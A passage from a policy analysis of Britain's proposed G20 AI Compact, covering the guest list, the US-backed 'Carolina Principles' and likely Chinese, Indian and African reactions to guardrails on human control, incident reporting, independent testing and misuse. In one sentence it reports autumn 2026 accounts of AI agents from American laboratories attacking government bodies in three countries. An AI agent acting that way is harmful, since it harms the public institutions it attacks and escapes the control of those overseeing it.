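Whether Britain invites South Africa matters for the Compact because South Africa is the only African country that belongs to the G20 in its own right. It was absent from Bletchley, and it used its own presidency to promote AI for African development. If Britain left it out, the African Union would probably object, and Britain would struggle to present the result as a G20 agreement. Inviting it could lose Britain some American goodwill, or even lead Washington to send a junior delegation. The reasons for inviting it are stronger, since an excluded member would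 have no obligation to follow the text.

Britain's guest list is just as uncertain. G20 hosts usually invite several non-member countries, and seven of the Southern governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration are non-members: Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya would be an obvious choice because it belongs to the network of AI safety institutes and was a partner country at this year's G7, along with Brazil, Egypt, India and South Korea, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Guests can speak but have no formal power to block a text, so any of the seven that Britain invited would be in much the same position as at Bletchley.

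### Washington's request for no new AI bodies

The United States has used its own G20 presidency to argue against new institutions for AI. Before a ministers' meeting in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September 2026, a White House official said Washington would ask members not to create any new AI oversight bodies. Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the American argument was about procedure. Washington was trying to prevent the creation of bodies that could write rules, rather than promoting rules it preferred. Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

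Ministers agreed on the "Carolina Principles" at the end of the meeting. According to *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, the principles are that governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid new regulatory bodies and consider what is lost by delaying new products. They are not binding, and leaders are due to adopt them in Miami. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* reports that ministers also announced an "AI Prosperity Compact" on training and public-private partnerships. Britain's Compact will therefore be the G20's second AI compact in about a year.

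Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). But the G20 has only 19 member countries, and Washington had excluded South Africa, so his figure does not show whether South Africa took part. China and Russia backed the principles, according to The Star, and Britain did too if the agreement was unanimous.

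The principles don't rule out the Compact. Existing bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could carry out independent checks, and the principles encourage governments and companies to work together on vetting new technology. But they make an AI version of the Financial Stability Board much less likely, because Washington could quote a text that every member had accepted a year earlier. Stan notes that the G20 cannot compel anyone but that governments cite its language when they act at home. The United States does not want a multilateral body like the Financial Stability Board for AI, but in the week of the North Carolina meeting the board's chair told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

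The principles are voluntary and leave each country to set its own rules, which many Southern governments like. These governments probably accepted them for those reasons, rather than because they share Washington's dislike of global institutions. China had founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai less than seven weeks earlier, and the G77 wants a larger role for the UN. Voluntary terms and the freedom to set their own rules could also lead Southern governments to support the Compact.

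Britain also inherits two G20 texts with different priorities. The Johannesburg leaders' declaration, made without the United States, treated AI mainly as a means of inclusive development, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. In North Carolina, ministers emphasised growth and light regulation. Neither text deals much with loss of control, so Britain will have to introduce the subject almost from scratch. The American G20 presidency may have left little other groundwork. The Star's *US hollows out G20 agenda* (2026), citing sources, reported in July that Washington was treating the Miami summit as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi.

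American policy could still change. Burnham points out that Trump has acknowledged some of AI's risks, although Stanciuc reports that Trump has also called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX".

### A deal between great powers or a coalition of the willing

Chatham House has recently recommended two strategies to Britain. In August, *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (Maddox, 2026) recommended "coalitions of the willing" on different subjects, including during the G20 presidency. In October, Chatham House suggested that Britain help middle powers cooperate on AI. But *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) says Britain needs the support of the United States and China to secure global guardrails against loss of control.

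Each strategy suits different parts of the Compact. A group of middle powers could share incident reports, compare tests and pay for training without waiting for the United States or China, but it could not ensure that people stay in control of models that American and Chinese companies build.

A coalition would also give the Southern members of the G20 less influence. They can block G20 decisions, which require consensus, but Britain could choose its coalition partners and go ahead without the rest. Enikos calls Burnham's plan a "coalition of the willing" and says he aims to unite rich countries around common standards. If that is accurate, Indonesia and South Africa have reason to insist on negotiating in the G20. Britain could reassure them by letting any country join the coalition and help revise its standards.

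### Early reactions to the Compact

The Compact was only days old in early December, and it was still unclear how China, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union regarded it. The only evidence for India is a remark by Narayan, a British minister, that the two governments agree on human control. China's criticism of Britain in November concerned hacking and came before the Compact, so it was not a rejection of it. The African Union's AI strategy dates from 2024, and its priorities may have changed as AI has advanced.

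Earlier statements by China, India and African governments suggest how they might respond to each guardrail. The assessments below are inferred from those statements and are not any government's stated view of the Compact. No African government has a frontier developer of its own, so the African assessments draw on several countries.

### Human control

China would probably accept this principle, because its own 2023 initiative called for human control of AI. It would object if "step in" meant that foreigners could halt a Chinese system. Open models are a further problem because developers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) describes China's offer of free AI to developing countries. China might suspect that a strict duty to intervene was aimed at its open models. According to The Star, a social media account linked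 to the state broadcaster CCTV has already accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology.

India has little to fear from the general principle, which Modi has already put to the G20. It would want Indian authorities to decide when to intervene in India.

African governments mostly depend on imported AI systems, so the right to switch one off could be valuable to them. Self-improving AI may seem remote from their immediate problems, but a system that gives bad medical advice in a local language also fails to do "what we want". Rwanda or Kenya might ask for wording that covers both problems.

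### Disclosure and incident reporting

This guardrail offers the most to countries without frontier developers, because they cannot easily find a model's faults themselves and the duty to report would fall on companies elsewhere. Breese mentions a series of reports in the autumn of 2026 that AI agents from American laboratories had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. An African ministry using the same agents would want to know quickly. It would mainly fear that developers would warn only their own governments and close allies, so it would probably ask for a reporting system open to every country.

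China would also gain from knowing more about failures in American models, but it would be reluctant to send details of its own companies' incidents to Britain, especially when a report could reveal a security weakness. In November it asked for rules on AI-related cyber risks at the UN, which suggests it would prefer a UN channel.

India has already asked for transparency, so it would probably accept mandatory reports to an Indian agency. It might resist a rule that made small Indian companies, which mostly adapt other companies' models, report as much as the companies that built those models.

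### Independent checks

China is most likely to object to this one, after staying out of agreements on testing frontier models at Bletchley and in Seoul. The word "independent" leaves room for compromise, because Chinese experts could be independent of a Chinese developer. Beijing might accept shared testing methods if its own institutions did the work and kept confidential details in China. Britain and the United States would then have to decide how far to trust the results.

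India would probably want the same arrangement, and its companies could gain work as auditors.

The problem for poor countries is cost, as Malawi told the UN dialogue. Burnham's offer of the AI Security Institute's expertise would help if it included training local testers or supporting a regional African institute, but the aid cuts might make governments doubt such a promise.

### Beneficial use and bad actors

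The last guardrail is the vaguest. Southern governments, like others, want AI for science and medicine, but they may fear the aim of keeping AI away from "bad actors", because someone has to decide who those are. China would worry that the phrase could justify more American restrictions on chips and models, particularly after Britain's warning about Chinese hacking in November. It would probably want a narrow definition, such as criminals and terrorists, and a statement that countries have equal rights to develop AI.

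India supports strict bans on using AI for crime and terrorism. It also wants open-source technology, which is difficult to keep from criminals, so it would have to balance the two. African governments have less to fear from a ban on misuse than from losing access. Chen reports that speakers at the Shanghai conference in July warned that a divided AI world could isolate emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich economies. The American order that briefly cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June showed how quickly access can end.

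All three would therefore have reasons to add a passage on access. They could cite Burnham's UN speech, in which he called for "access to powerful models", in Koopman's paraphrase. It is unclear whether he meant access for safety testers or for other countries, and the guardrails do not mention access. Britain could easily add a general sentence about it, but firmly promising models or computing power would be harder, because American companies own most of both and Washington can restrict their export.
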